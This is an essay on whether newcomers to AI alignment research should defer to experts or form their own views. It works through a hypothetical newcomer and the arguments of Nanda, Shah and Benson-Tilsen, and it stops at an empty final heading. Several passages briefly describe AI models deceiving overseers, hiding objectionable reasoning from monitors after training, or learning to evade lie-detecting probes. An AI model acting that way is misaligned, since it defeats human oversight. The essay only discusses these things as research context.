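# Whether new alignment researchers should defer or form their own views early

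## The choice a newcomer faces

AI alignment research is work on making advanced AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. People who enter the field get two pieces of advice that are in tension. One is to find an experienced researcher and learn by working on that person's problems, taking a good deal on trust. The other is to think the subject through for themselves early on. *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, which Neel Nanda wrote in 2022 while working at the AI company Anthropic, recounts how this second demand almost made one researcher give up on the field.

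Beginners in any science have to decide how much to rely on other people's judgment. The decision is harder in alignment because researchers disagree about what the problem is and cannot test their plans on the systems the plans are meant for.

### What alignment researchers work on

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry about AI alignment to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Organised work on alignment grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Most academics regarded the field as fringe until recently, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and much of the research now happens inside AI companies or at small non-profits, with less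 at universities.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers mean that a system reliably does the task a user sets it. Others mean that it does not worsen social ills such as misinformation or discrimination. The people who first used the phrase "AI alignment", around 2016, meant that future systems more capable than humans should not pursue goals of their own and take control. Most advice to newcomers comes from people worried about such a takeover.

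These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements is clear progress for someone concerned about misinformation, but it may be a step backward for someone concerned about takeover unless safeguards come with it, because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

Researchers mostly work within an *agenda*, a research programme with its own account of the problem and of what would help. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety work lists dozens. Interpretability researchers study what the components of a trained neural network compute, hoping to predict how the model will act in untested situations. AI control researchers assume that a powerful model may be working against its overseers, and design procedures to get useful work from it anyway. Others monitor the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, looking for signs of deception before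 any harm follows.

Each agenda has a *theory of impact*, an account of how the research would reduce the risk from AI, and these theories rest on different guesses about the future. Much of the work at AI companies adjusts a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. According to Arb Research's summary, the case for relying on this assumes, among many other things, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Control researchers plan for a model that already deceives. A newcomer choosing between the two is partly betting on how soon and how easily models will learn to deceive.

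This is why some researchers call the field *pre-paradigmatic*. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared concepts and methods by which scientists in a mature field recognise a good question and a good answer. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, applies the term to alignment because researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods with which to make progress, though they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need explaining. The label probably fits some agendas better than others. Interpretability researchers share tools and can build on one another's results, but people outside the agenda don't agree that the results matter. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch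 of the agenda "misguided". A doctoral student in organic chemistry would hear much the same account of what counts as progress from her supervisor as from the rest of the profession, whereas in alignment the answer depends a good deal on whom a newcomer asks.

### Why feedback is weak

Alignment plans are often made for systems that do not exist yet. Researchers who worry about takeover have no generally superhuman AI to align, as Jha and colleagues point out, so they study today's models and the features of those models that look like goals or preferences. It is debatable whether results from these substitutes will hold for superhuman AI.

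The stand-in can also improve while the thing it is supposed to measure gets worse, without anyone noticing until later. Suppose a developer trains a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable. The bad behaviour may continue, and the developer has lost the evidence that would have exposed it. Jha and colleagues mention this as a standing worry among people focused on takeover.

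Alignment researchers do get feedback, though it tends to come quickly on small questions and slowly or never on large ones. In one project, Anthropic's research fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those sequences. The second model picked up the preference, even when the numbers were rigorously filtered, but only when both models derived from the same base model. These are definite findings, and the experiment could have come out the other way. But it could not show whether studying this kind of transmission will matter for systems far more capable than the ones the fellows used.

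Nanda suggests asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world, and whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because a mathematician finds out whether a proof works. By that test, a senior researcher's opinion on which alignment agenda will succeed deserves less automatic trust than a mathematician's opinion on a theorem. But a newcomer gets no more feedback on her own opinion than the expert does, and she has spent fewer years hearing objections to it. Weak feedback is therefore a reason to be less confident in anyone's view of the large questions, and I doubt it is enough to decide whose view to act on.

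### Four decisions

Advice to defer, or to think for oneself, often leaves out which decisions it applies to. A newcomer could defer to others on at least four: whether to work on AI risk at all, which research agenda to join, which project to take, and how to make the small daily choices in research.

Ines, a hypothetical newcomer, has just finished a master's degree in statistics. She has read the arguments that AI systems could escape human control and finds them plausible, but she could not defend them against a determined sceptic. Two former teachers whose judgment she trusts take the arguments seriously, so she does too. This is *deference*, which means holding a belief or choosing work because a trusted person does, without being able to reconstruct the reasons. She still has to decide whom to trust, because eminent people disagree. Jha and colleagues cite Yoshua Bengio among the AI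 researchers who treat takeover as an important concern, and Yann LeCun among those who have dismissed it as overblown.

The newcomer also relies on someone else's judgment when she joins an agenda. An interpretability researcher offers her a place and explains why he thinks the work matters. She can repeat his explanation but couldn't answer an objection to it. This does her little harm for now, since she can do competent work on interpretability without having compared it with other agendas, and she can move in a year if she changes her mind.

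The newcomer partly defers to her mentor on which project to do. Her mentor proposes three, and she picks the one closest to what she knows, which is to train a probe to flag when a language model asserts something that it internally represents as false. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

Once the work starts, following someone else is no longer enough. In her second week, her probe is right on 96% of the test statements. That could be a discovery, or the false statements in her data could happen to be longer than the true ones, so that the probe has learned to measure length. She could spend the afternoon ruling this out, try a second model, or start writing. Questions like this come up several times a day, and she sees her mentor for an hour a week. Suppose she asks him anyway, and he tells her to balance the lengths. She does, then notices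 that most of the false statements are about geography. His instruction doesn't help with this unless she understood the reason for it, which is that a classifier will use any regularity that separates two groups, whether or not it is the one the researcher cares about. Deferring to him means following the instruction without that understanding. If she has it, she can deal with geography, and whatever turns up after that, on her own.

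Here she needs an *own view*, which many of the advice texts call an "inside view". This is a model of the question that she can argue from, explain and apply to new cases. She needs one about probes long before she needs one about the future of AI. *Research taste* is the closely related judgment about which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing. Nanda describes it as a framework that guides the many small decisions and trade-offs of a researcher's day. He thinks the point of a mentor is to lend the student such a framework until she has absorbed it. *Apprenticeship* is learning in this way, by working on a mentor's agenda under the mentor's direction. An apprentice therefore begins by relying on her mentor's judgment, even in her daily choices, and gradually comes to understand it. Someone who builds software to another person's specification can get by with less, and Nanda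 accepts that a person can be a great research assistant or engineer without a clear view of the larger questions.

It is less certain how far the daily choices can be separated from the larger ones. Nanda keeps them separate, since good intuitions about how to do research in an area do not show that the area reduces risk, and a person can do good research that does not reduce it. Still, the larger questions affect some daily choices. Ines will have to choose how sensitive to make her probe, and that depends on what the probe is for. Someone monitoring millions of conversations cannot investigate every false alarm, whereas someone auditing a single model before release can tolerate many. To choose sensibly, she needs to understand at least her mentor's theory of impact well enough to draw conclusions from it, but she does not need to have decided that interpretability beats AI control.

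Suppose Ines's own reasoning leads her to think that probes like hers are 70% likely to fail on much more capable models. Her mentor and his colleagues know her argument, have run many more experiments, and put the figure nearer 30%. Her own view is still 70%, but her *all-things-considered view*, the belief she would bet on after giving weight to what other informed people think, might be 40%. She can hold both without contradiction, as long as she makes clear which one she is reporting.

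The phrase "inside view" has different meanings in forecasting and in alignment circles. A forecaster estimating how long Ines's project will take can look up how long similar projects took, which is the outside view, or reason from the details of her plan, which is the inside view. Forecasters generally put more trust in the base rate from similar projects. In alignment circles, Nanda notes, the "outside view" usually means relying on what respected people believe, and the "inside view" is more highly regarded. A newcomer who confuses the two meanings could take praise for independent reasoning as praise for ignoring base rates.

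### How people enter the field in 2026

The field is small, though its size depends on who is counted. Tallies of organisations that work on AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs, show roughly 600 full-time posts in technical research in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, and perhaps 500 more in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. They miss people who do similar research under another name, especially at universities. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed in March that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Yet Arb Research puts the number who adjust model behaviour through training, mostly at AI companies, above 500 "in some sense", though plenty of people would call that ordinary product work. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from a definition that includes any research aimed at preventing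 or reducing harms from AI, which would make the field much larger, but in practice researchers draw the line more narrowly.

There is no standard way into alignment research. Many people start with a course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact or ARENA, then join a mentored fellowship lasting a few months. MATS, one of the best known, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Fellows and mentors choose the research direction together, and fellows become more independent over time. Strong fellows may get a funded extension of six to twelve months (MATS, *Summer 2026*). MATS pays $5,000 a month for its ten-week autumn programme, plus $8,000 a month for computing (MATS 2026). Anthropic also runs a fellowship, and OpenAI opened a pilot in September 2026 that lasts until February. Other people take a doctorate, go straight to a job at an AI company, or work alone on a grant.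 Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individual researchers concerned with transformative AI, according to Transformer.

People often combine these routes. One researcher listed in *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the ERA fellowship, already had a doctorate in alignment and two earlier fellowships, including MATS. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another mentoring programme, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

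Demand for places has grown much faster than the field. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, Transformer reports. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026. The process also forces part of the choice early, because someone who hopes to learn from a mentor which agenda is worth joining has to pick the mentor first. Applicants first picked the research tracks that interested them, such as empirical work or theory, and those who got far enough then applied to particular mentors.

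## What a view of one's own is for

Ines could rely on her mentor for years and still do useful work. Whether she should also form her own view depends on what she wants it for, and people who tell newcomers to form one have different purposes in mind. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher now at Google DeepMind, made this difference clear in an exchange of online comments.

### Nanda's four reasons

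Nanda lists four reasons for a newcomer to form her own views: to have true beliefs, to keep the research community thinking well, to stay motivated, and to do better research. He ranks motivation first for himself, then research quality, with the community's thinking far behind, and he leaves true beliefs out of the ranking.

Motivation matters to him because he overthinks things and finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. He calls this a fact about personal psychology, so it gives Ines a reason only if she is like him. Even then, it applies to her largest choices, which are whether to work on AI risk and which agenda to join. She can stay motivated without a deep conviction about details such as the length of test statements.

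The community-health argument for forming one's own views is that newcomers and experts make different mistakes. A newcomer may be wrong more often than the best researchers and still notice something they all missed. Nanda accepts this but would give it at most 5% of his effort. One reader thought that was too low, because the arguments for working on AI safety had improved a great deal in two years as more people published their own. The counterargument is that the gain looks small when divided among everyone who tried, and that the people most ready to give up would probably have added the least.

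Nanda does draw one habit from it. When he reports a belief, he separates his own view from his all-things-considered view. Suppose he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob wouldn't rely on Alice's judgment alone, but he sees two people who believe in the problem, so he works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three believers and can't tell that they all rely on Alice's reasons. Economists call this pattern an information cascade. The habit takes Ines only a few extra words when she explains why she does interpretability.

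### Whether her own view would be truer

Nanda doubts the reason most people would give first for forming their own views, which is that it leads to more accurate beliefs. It doesn't seem hard to him to find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a question for longer, and to adopt their beliefs, especially if he averages the views of several. He does this with biosecurity, where he trusts people like Greg Lewis.

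*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) makes the general argument with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about a claim. They are peers, meaning they are equally likely to be further from the truth. Adam puts the claim at 80% and Beatrice puts it at 40%. Neither has grounds for thinking the other is the one who made a mistake, so both should move to 60%, the midpoint. This holds even if they never discuss the claim and only learn each other's number. Adam's 80% already reflects his arguments, so giving them more weight would count them twice.

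Ines is not a peer of the people she would disagree with, so by the same reasoning she should move most of the way towards them. In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, which sums up and extends his earlier post, Nanda proposes two crude ways to do this. She could list the five alignment researchers she rates most highly and go with the majority on every question, or pick one of the five at random and believe everything that person believes. He thinks neither is great, but predicts that both would be more accurate than the vast majority of views people form for themselves.

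Nanda argues that a view feeling true to the person who holds it is poor evidence for it, because many people hold contradictory views with equal conviction. Nobody can reason out the whole subject alone, either. Working out when AI might match human abilities requires understanding economics, computer hardware, international relations, finance and deep learning, and Nanda guesses that no one in the world is close to being an expert in all of them.

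Nanda offers no data for his prediction, and there are reasons to discount the vote of five leading researchers. They read one another and sometimes trained together, so their five opinions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. But the same objection applies to Ines, whose own view comes mostly from reading those five. A more serious problem is that she has to choose the five herself, and she will tend to choose the researchers with the highest status. Status is a loose guide to who is right when feedback is weak, though weak feedback also makes her own opinion less reliable.

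This argument is about bets, so it covers whether to work on AI risk and which agenda to join. Experts have opinions on both that Ines can look up and count. It does not cover her daily choices, because she has no such opinions to consult on questions like why most of the false statements in her data are about geography.

### Better research rather than truer belief

In a comment on Nanda's post, Shah objected that Nanda had started from the wrong reason. Shah took no side in the long-running argument over whether people reach correct conclusions more often by deferring to experts or by reasoning for themselves. He thought the argument mostly irrelevant to research, because researchers are trying to add to what people know, and they need a detailed model of the problem to do that, even if an expert's conclusions are right more often than theirs.

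Shah illustrated this with an example. Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an alignment expert whose judgment he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. She answers that it is probably the robustness of neural networks, meaning roughly how well they hold up under unusual conditions. Her answer rests on a detailed picture of how AI systems might fail and what might prevent it, but Bob hears only the word "robustness". Alice might care about whether a system keeps to its intended goal in situations it never met in training, while Bob spends a year making an image classifier harder to fool with doctored photographs. That is also robustness research, but it may be of no use for what she had in mind. Shah gives such a project perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress.

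Suppose Bob first thinks about how solving robustness would reduce the risk, and comes to believe that another topic is more valuable, which in Shah's example is impact regularisation (training a system to avoid large side effects). Shah grants that Alice is more likely to be right about which topic matters, and that Bob should bet on her if he had to pick a side. But Bob has to choose what to work on, and he has perhaps a 50% chance of making valuable progress on a topic he understands, compared with 1% on robustness. Robustness would be the better choice only if progress on it were worth more than 50 times as much as progress on impact regularisation, and Shah thinks it probably isn't.

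The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1%. At 5%, Alice's topic need only be ten times as valuable as Bob's. If she meets Bob every week, reads his plans and tells him in the first month that doctored photographs are beside the point, his chance might rise to 25%, and her topic would need to be only twice as valuable. Shah himself added that if Alice were around to mentor Bob, carrying out her agenda would probably do more good than either of the other two options.

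Bob's trust in Alice still affects the calculation, through the value he assigns to each topic. Suppose progress on robustness is worth 100 units. Bob thinks progress on impact regularisation would be worth the same, Alice thinks it would be worth nothing, and Bob is 90% sure she is right. He should then value it at 10. Without Alice's mentoring, he can expect 1 unit from working on robustness and 5 from impact regularisation, so he should follow his own view even though he believes it is probably wrong. With her mentoring, he can expect 25 from robustness, so he should follow her view. His opinion of Alice's judgment is the same in both cases, but mentoring gives him more of her model.

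So the example is an argument against deferring from a distance, when a newcomer takes a topic from an expert's talk or blog post and works on it alone. Ines, who sees her mentor for an hour a week, is somewhere between the two Bobs. The distinction also fits Shah's (2021) *FAQ* for people who want to become alignment researchers, which separates research leads, who generate agendas, from research helpers, who need less research experience and generally carry out projects that leads propose. The Bob who works alone with only the word "robustness" to go on is doing a lead's job with less guidance than a helper gets.

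Nanda agreed with most of this. He said he had undersold the point for anyone who wants to lead research, but that he had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, who often felt the same pressure to form a view. Shah had assumed the audience was researchers. He would ask people in those other roles only to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to a question they haven't heard before. He had once considered a test for this that plenty of people who can recite the case for AI risk would fail. The person would have to describe an experiment, in enough detail for a programmer to build it today, in which an AI agent pursues some intermediate aim that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources.

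They differed more over what counts as understanding. Nanda is more excited by a newcomer who can explain what five leading researchers believe and why than by one who has confident views of her own but only a vague idea of theirs. He thinks understanding comes before judging and matters more. Shah had trouble picturing someone who understands a view well enough to predict how its holder would respond to new evidence but can't evaluate the view. Nanda gave himself as an example. He could see why powerful AI would be close if models keep improving with scale, but not why people were so confident that they would. He was comfortable treating that part as a black box and trusting better-informed people. Shah replied that this was the part Nanda didn't understand, and that their difference was mostly semantic.

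New alignment researchers can defer on a question as long as none of their decisions depends on the answer. Ines, for example, can defer on whether human-level AI will arrive in five years or thirty, because the answer changes little about how she trains a probe this month. But she can't leave it to her mentor to understand why a classifier picks up irrelevant regularities, because that affects almost everything about how she trains the probe.

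Shah's argument therefore applies to the choice of project and, most strongly, to the daily choices within it. He was less firm about the choice of agenda. He thought a broad view helps with that decision, but he also called it "a pretty reasonable strategy" to pick an area by deferring and build a view only inside that area. Some jobs require even less of a view. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said that his team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation. Someone who joins to do that work has to know the method and the organisation well, but can presumably accept colleagues' reasons for using the method.

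### Committing to an agenda at 10%

Even if Ines needs a detailed model to do good research, she need not think it is probably true. In Nanda's toy example, the world has ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. Ines can't tell which of them is more likely to be right, so her all-things-considered view gives each a 10% chance. Nanda thinks she should pick one at random, adopt that person's views completely and commit fully to their agenda. He argues that she will get so much more done this way that it has a much higher expected value than dividing her effort in proportion to her beliefs, even if only one of the ten is correct.

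Whether that follows depends on how research output grows with time. Suppose Ines has 1,000 hours, and only her output on the correct agenda counts. If output is proportional to hours, committing to one agenda gives her a 10% chance of producing 1,000 units, or 100 in expectation. If she splits her time equally across the agendas, she is certain to spend 100 hours on the correct one and produce 100 units. The expected output is the same, so in this case Nanda's advice offers no advantage.

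Now suppose that output grows as hours to the power 1.5, so that doubling her time on an agenda nearly triples her output. A thousand hours on one agenda yield about 31,600 units, and a 10% chance of that is worth about 3,160. Splitting the hours yields 100 to the power 1.5, or 1,000 units, so committing is about 3.2 times as good. With ten agendas and an exponent *a*, committing is 10 to the power *a* − 1 times as good as splitting, so splitting is better when *a* is below 1. At an exponent of 0.5, splitting is about 3.2 times as good.

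For a newcomer, an exponent above 1 is plausible, because she spends most of her first hundred hours on any agenda learning the tools and finding out which of her ideas other people have already tried. Starting on ten agendas this way may produce nothing. Nobody seems to have measured the exponent, though, and it probably falls as the easy results in an area run out, so an experienced researcher in an exhausted area might do better to divide her time among several agendas.

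The example assumes other things as well:

- Exactly one of the ten researchers is right, and work on the other nine agendas is worth nothing. In practice a good probe might help someone who works on AI control.
- Ines learns nothing along the way about which agenda is correct. If she would find out within six months that hers is failing, she could move, and committing costs her less than the example implies.
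- She cares only about the average result. Committing leaves a 90% chance that her thousand hours come to nothing, whereas splitting always produces something. A funder with a hundred newcomers can ignore this, provided that they don't all choose the same agenda.
- She really has no idea who is right. If she could identify a researcher with a 30% chance, committing to that agenda would be worth three times as much, whatever the exponent.

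The last of these makes true belief matter again. Ines can do no better than choose at random only if neither her own thinking nor anyone else's can raise one agenda's chance of being right above 10%. How long she should spend trying is a question of timing. Nanda's point still holds in a narrower form. Once Ines has chosen, she gains by working as if the agenda were right, and she can do so honestly while telling anyone who asks that she gives it a 10% chance. Some people will find that uncomfortable, and if motivation matters as much to them as it does to Nanda, they may not manage it.

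The example covers the choice of agenda and, by extension, the projects and daily choices that follow from it, but not whether to work on AI risk in the first place. Nanda also supports deference on the agenda in another way. He would fund nearly every safety researcher who has an idea for an agenda, including those he thinks are badly wrong, and he wants each of them to have enough people to carry it out. A newcomer who joins the agenda that suits her best and defers about its merits helps bring that about.

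### Deferring without noticing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, treats deference as the condition newcomers start in rather than something they choose. He spent about a decade on what he regards as the hard part of alignment, and he tells newcomers to assume that they are already deferring on many important questions. He calls this normal and necessary, but thinks it will probably keep them from contributing much to the hardest problems. He therefore says they have to find out where they are deferring, then gradually doubt and investigate those points for themselves.

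Benson-Tilsen worries most about background questions, which determine what a person goes on to investigate. One is whether experiments on today's models can teach anyone much about far more capable ones. Ines in effect answered that question when she accepted a place in an interpretability group, perhaps without realizing it. He says people often go for years without questioning their answers, and by then they have built their careers on them.

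He was such a person himself. In *The problem of graceful deference*, also from 2025, he recalls how he explained his work on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, in about 2016. He would say that decision theory shows what sorts of agents are possible, which helps in understanding the range of agents one could design, and that this might reveal how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he was working on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics. The long answer was also true, and he could explain it and argue from it. By the usual test he had a view of his own, but that view wasn't what had led him to work on decision theory.

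This makes deference harder to detect than the usual definition suggests, because a capable person can reconstruct reasons for nearly anything she is already doing. Benson-Tilsen lists better signs in *Tools for deferring gracefully*. A person may be deferring if an idea comes to mind with somebody's name attached, if she can't say what would change her mind or what the alternative would look like, or if she feels nervous about stating the opposite. Ines could try this on the sentence "interpretability will help us catch deceptive models" by noticing whether she hears it in someone else's voice.

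Nanda noticed much the same thing about himself. His account of why AI is dangerous had grown from a vague worry about powerful intelligence into a specific story about how training can produce a system with the wrong objective. He could see that the detailed version still took a good deal on trust, including that human-level AI will come and that it will come through deep learning. He was content with that, since an interpretability researcher can do her work without settling either point. Benson-Tilsen is thinking of researchers who want to understand what values are, or how any mind comes to have them, and whose work is to study the questions Nanda leaves unexamined.

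Benson-Tilsen intends his advice for a narrow audience. He excludes governance work and people who mainly want a job in the field. He doesn't especially recommend that anyone work on the hard problems, because he thinks stopping research towards general AI is more important and enhancing human intelligence is a better investment. He also warns that he gives his advice without evidence or caveats, and that he doesn't know whether his mentoring of others succeeded. His advice is best read as a report from experience by someone very pessimistic about the problem.

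In Nanda's toy example, one of ten researchers is right, but Benson-Tilsen believes that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. He compares the task to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology, and some interpretability work to learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses and telescopes. He allows that research which makes the dangers clear to other people may matter more at present than real alignment research. If he is right, a newcomer who commits to a randomly chosen existing agenda will accomplish almost nothing, and somebody has to start a new one. But Ines can check whether he is right only by doing years of the kind of work he recommends. Until then, she would also be taking it on trust that the field has its foundations wrong.

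Benson-Tilsen doesn't think newcomers become independent by announcing doubts. He warns of a trap he calls the "Outside the Box" Box, in which people told to question assumptions pick the easiest one and ask what alignment even is, or what an AI is supposed to be aligned to. He considers these real questions without satisfactory answers, and thinks nobody should defer on them. Often, though, the person asking is using them to avoid hearing what someone in the field has learned. A newcomer might ask at a group meeting whether a language model can believe anything at all. The question is fair, but asking it instead of finding out why earlier lie-detecting probes failed is *premature contrarianism*, which means rejecting established views before understanding the arguments for them. Benson-Tilsen's remedy is to study closely what others have concluded while continuing to doubt the background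 beliefs one started from.

Benson-Tilsen's advice to mentors conflicts with Nanda's picture of apprenticeship. Nanda prioritized absorbing as many of his mentor's frameworks as he could. Benson-Tilsen thinks mentors of very motivated students should give firm advice that is as abstract as possible, as a climbing coach might say "try more different methods" and let the student work out which ones. He also opposes telling a student to defer to a particular person on a key question, because the student may forget the person but still remember to defer on that question.

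Wei Dai, who had argued against several of Yudkowsky's strategic choices when Yudkowsky made them, went further in the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*. He said that someone planning a career on AI risk could first become an expert on the strategic questions and not defer on them at all. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question would take at least a whole career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them when he was young and starting to think about how to help. Between roughly 2016 and 2019, Benson-Tilsen had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer and to become experts on key questions, even if it took great effort. But he thinks that some deference is unavoidable, and that much of the harm comes from hiding it.

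So Benson-Tilsen asks people to say openly when they are deferring. *Tools for deferring gracefully* ranks original work highest, open deference second, and deferring while pretending otherwise lowest. He finds open deference respectable enough. He also borrows an idea from Descartes, who settled on a provisional code to live by before he began doubting everything. Ines could likewise keep working on her probe, on her mentor's terms, while seriously doubting on her own time whether interpretability is worth doing. Benson-Tilsen's argument is about that larger doubt, which covers which agenda to join and whether alignment research is the right response to AI risk at all. It applies to projects and daily choices only for the few who set out to work on the problems he has in mind.

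### Where copying fails

One reader of Nanda's post replied that the point of having one's own view is to generalise to new cases, which a view copied from a respected person doesn't do. If so, copying does no harm in the parts of the work that require no new thought. The reader suggested that newcomers pick people they respect and work in the direction those people recommend, without trying to reason out AI safety from first principles, and then form their own view of one particular piece of the problem.

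A commenter on *Dangers of deference*, an earlier post by Benson-Tilsen, proposed a similar rule, that people exploring a field should defer about what is worth investigating but keep their own judgment about what is true. When someone he trusts is confident of a surprising claim, he makes a note to look into it but doesn't change his beliefs. Another commenter thought that delegating one's beliefs makes people much more efficient and probably more accurate, as long as they delegate to mainstream thinkers and avoid contrarians. That is good advice in medicine, but it is hard to follow in alignment because there is hardly a mainstream view on which agenda to choose.

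In the same discussion, Benson-Tilsen warned that people often copy what an expert does and infer the expert's beliefs from it, and that the inferred beliefs tend to be cruder than the real ones. Suppose Ines's mentor always trains his probes on the middle layers of a model. She concludes that he believes truth is represented there, and designs her next experiment around it. In fact he started with the middle layers because they gave decent results on a small model in 2024, and he would be glad if someone tried the others. Nanda paraphrases a researcher's view back to them and asks what he has got wrong. If Ines had done the same, she would have quickly found her mistake.

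Whether each of the four decisions needs new thought depends on the person making it. Thousands of people have already considered whether to work on AI risk, so Ines can act on their thinking. She can do the same when choosing an agenda, unless Benson-Tilsen is right that none of the existing ones is good enough. She has to think through her daily choices herself, because nobody else has looked at her data. Whether she needs new thought to choose a project depends on who proposes the options. When her mentor proposes three, he has done the new thinking and she can pick the one that suits her best, but the first time she has to propose one herself, she will need much of the model he used to come up with his.

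## Which comes first: skill, a survey or a view

Within a year or so Ines will have to propose her own project, and experienced researchers disagree about how she should spend the months before that. Some think she should learn to run experiments and leave the larger questions for later. Others think she should work through the problem before she tries to contribute, or compare several agendas before committing to one. She will eventually need both practice and understanding, so the order mostly determines what she has to take on trust in her early decisions.

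### Starting with projects

Nanda advises newcomers to start research almost at once. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he tells beginners to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In that time, they write a small language model from scratch and learn a few standard techniques well enough to code them. He warns academics in particular against reading papers for months before writing any code. Over the next two to four weeks, beginners do throwaway projects of one to five days each, and spend at least an hour after each one working out what they would do differently. They then move on to sprints of one or two weeks, and drop a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks really promising.

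Nanda orders the skills by how quickly beginners get feedback on them. They know within minutes whether their code runs, but may need months to learn whether they picked a good problem. He therefore tells them not to worry about research taste at first, and instead to extend a published paper slightly, for instance, or take a problem from a mentor. He also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. He thinks being badly wrong once or twice is good for them, and a mistake on a three-day project wastes little time.

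Views on the larger questions are meant to form alongside this work. In 2022 Nanda suggested spending about 10% of one's time on strategy and high-level thinking over the long run, and more at the start when facing a big decision such as a choice of career. For Ines, 10% would be about four hours a week, or 50 hours in her first three months. That is enough time to understand her mentor's theory of impact, but not to decide whether advanced AI threatens humanity. Nanda thinks that question is much harder than most thesis topics, and a doctoral student needs several years to form a good view of one narrow area. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he still called himself very confused.

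The drawback of starting this way is that the beginner takes the agenda on trust, and agendas go out of date. Nanda says interpretability has fads. Researchers crowd into a topic for a year or so, find its limitations and leave, while newcomers catching up from the published papers keep working on it. He counts much of the recent work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, as a fad, including some papers he helped write. He was also once very excited about reverse-engineering a model completely, and now thinks that hope is basically doomed. Someone who learned from him in 2022 and adopted that goal would still have useful experimental skills, but he has since given up the goal. However, Nanda changed his mind because of results that he and others got by doing the work, and a newcomer who spent 2022 reading and thinking probably couldn't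 have predicted them.

Nanda's guide is for people going into interpretability, which he considers unusually easy to learn alone because the experiments are cheap and quick. It mostly assumes they have already chosen their agenda. A recent graduate starting out alone asked in a comment on the guide about a "Stage 0", meaning how long to spend choosing between interpretability and other agendas before learning the basics. In the guide, Nanda suggests that people who care about safety check whether a more neglected area, such as AI control, also appeals to them.

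### Starting with the problem

Shah did nearly the opposite. He recalls forming his views by locking himself in his room for months and thinking about safety. He read other people's writing and talked to fellow graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, who were also trying to orient themselves. He did some safety work during that time, but thinks it was mostly irrelevant to how his views developed.

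Shah argues that people come to understand the topic they work on. Someone who spends a year training models on human feedback will learn what goes wrong with it, but not necessarily whether it is the right thing to work on. Nobody can run experiments on an AI far more capable than people, so Shah thinks people get experience with the overall question by thinking about it. Nanda had advised newcomers not to shut themselves away like monks, but to try things, fail and hear criticism. After reading Shah's account, he acknowledged that his advice might not generalise, since he finds long periods of isolation hard and exhausting.

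To form a view, Nanda recommends starting from a large claim, such as that it is valuable to work on reducing the risk from AI, and repeatedly breaking it into smaller claims. Shah agrees that a view is more detailed the further its holder can go before she has to defer, but he is less sure that beginners can build a view this way, because their first breakdowns will be bad and will change over time. Ines might start by asking whether probes can detect lies, and discover months later that researchers disagree mainly about whether a capable model could learn to evade them. So she would spend some of her thinking time finding out which questions to think about. Even Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another experienced alignment researcher, break down the case for working on AI safety differently.

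A newcomer who follows this order produces little for months. Shah had time for this because he was a graduate student, and he learned how to do research separately, by practising it and taking advice from his advisers. A newcomer on a ten-week fellowship doesn't have enough time to do the same.

Benson-Tilsen recommends a more demanding version to the few people who want to work on the hardest problems. He suggests they start with complete proposals for a safe and useful AI and look for the fundamental reason each one cannot work. After breaking five, they should take a break, then devise one or two of their own and break those too. He thinks beginners should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He prefers complete proposals because people who work only on a component don't learn to notice when a plan has just moved the difficulty to a part nobody is examining. He suggests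 reading some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and not much more, since in his opinion the field has failed even to state its problems well. He admits that people who work this way are less likely to find funding, posts or mentors, and advises them to keep a way out.

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives beginners the opposite advice. He meets many junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research", and tells them to assume it is useless until they have turned it into code or theorems themselves. He makes an exception for working out how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, though he finds most of that work too vague as well. He thinks researchers might be able to work mainly at a high level after years of hands-on experience, but can't plan to start there. This conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's advice more than with Shah's, because Shah spent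 his months alone deciding what to believe and work on, and didn't offer that thinking as research.

### Starting with a comparison

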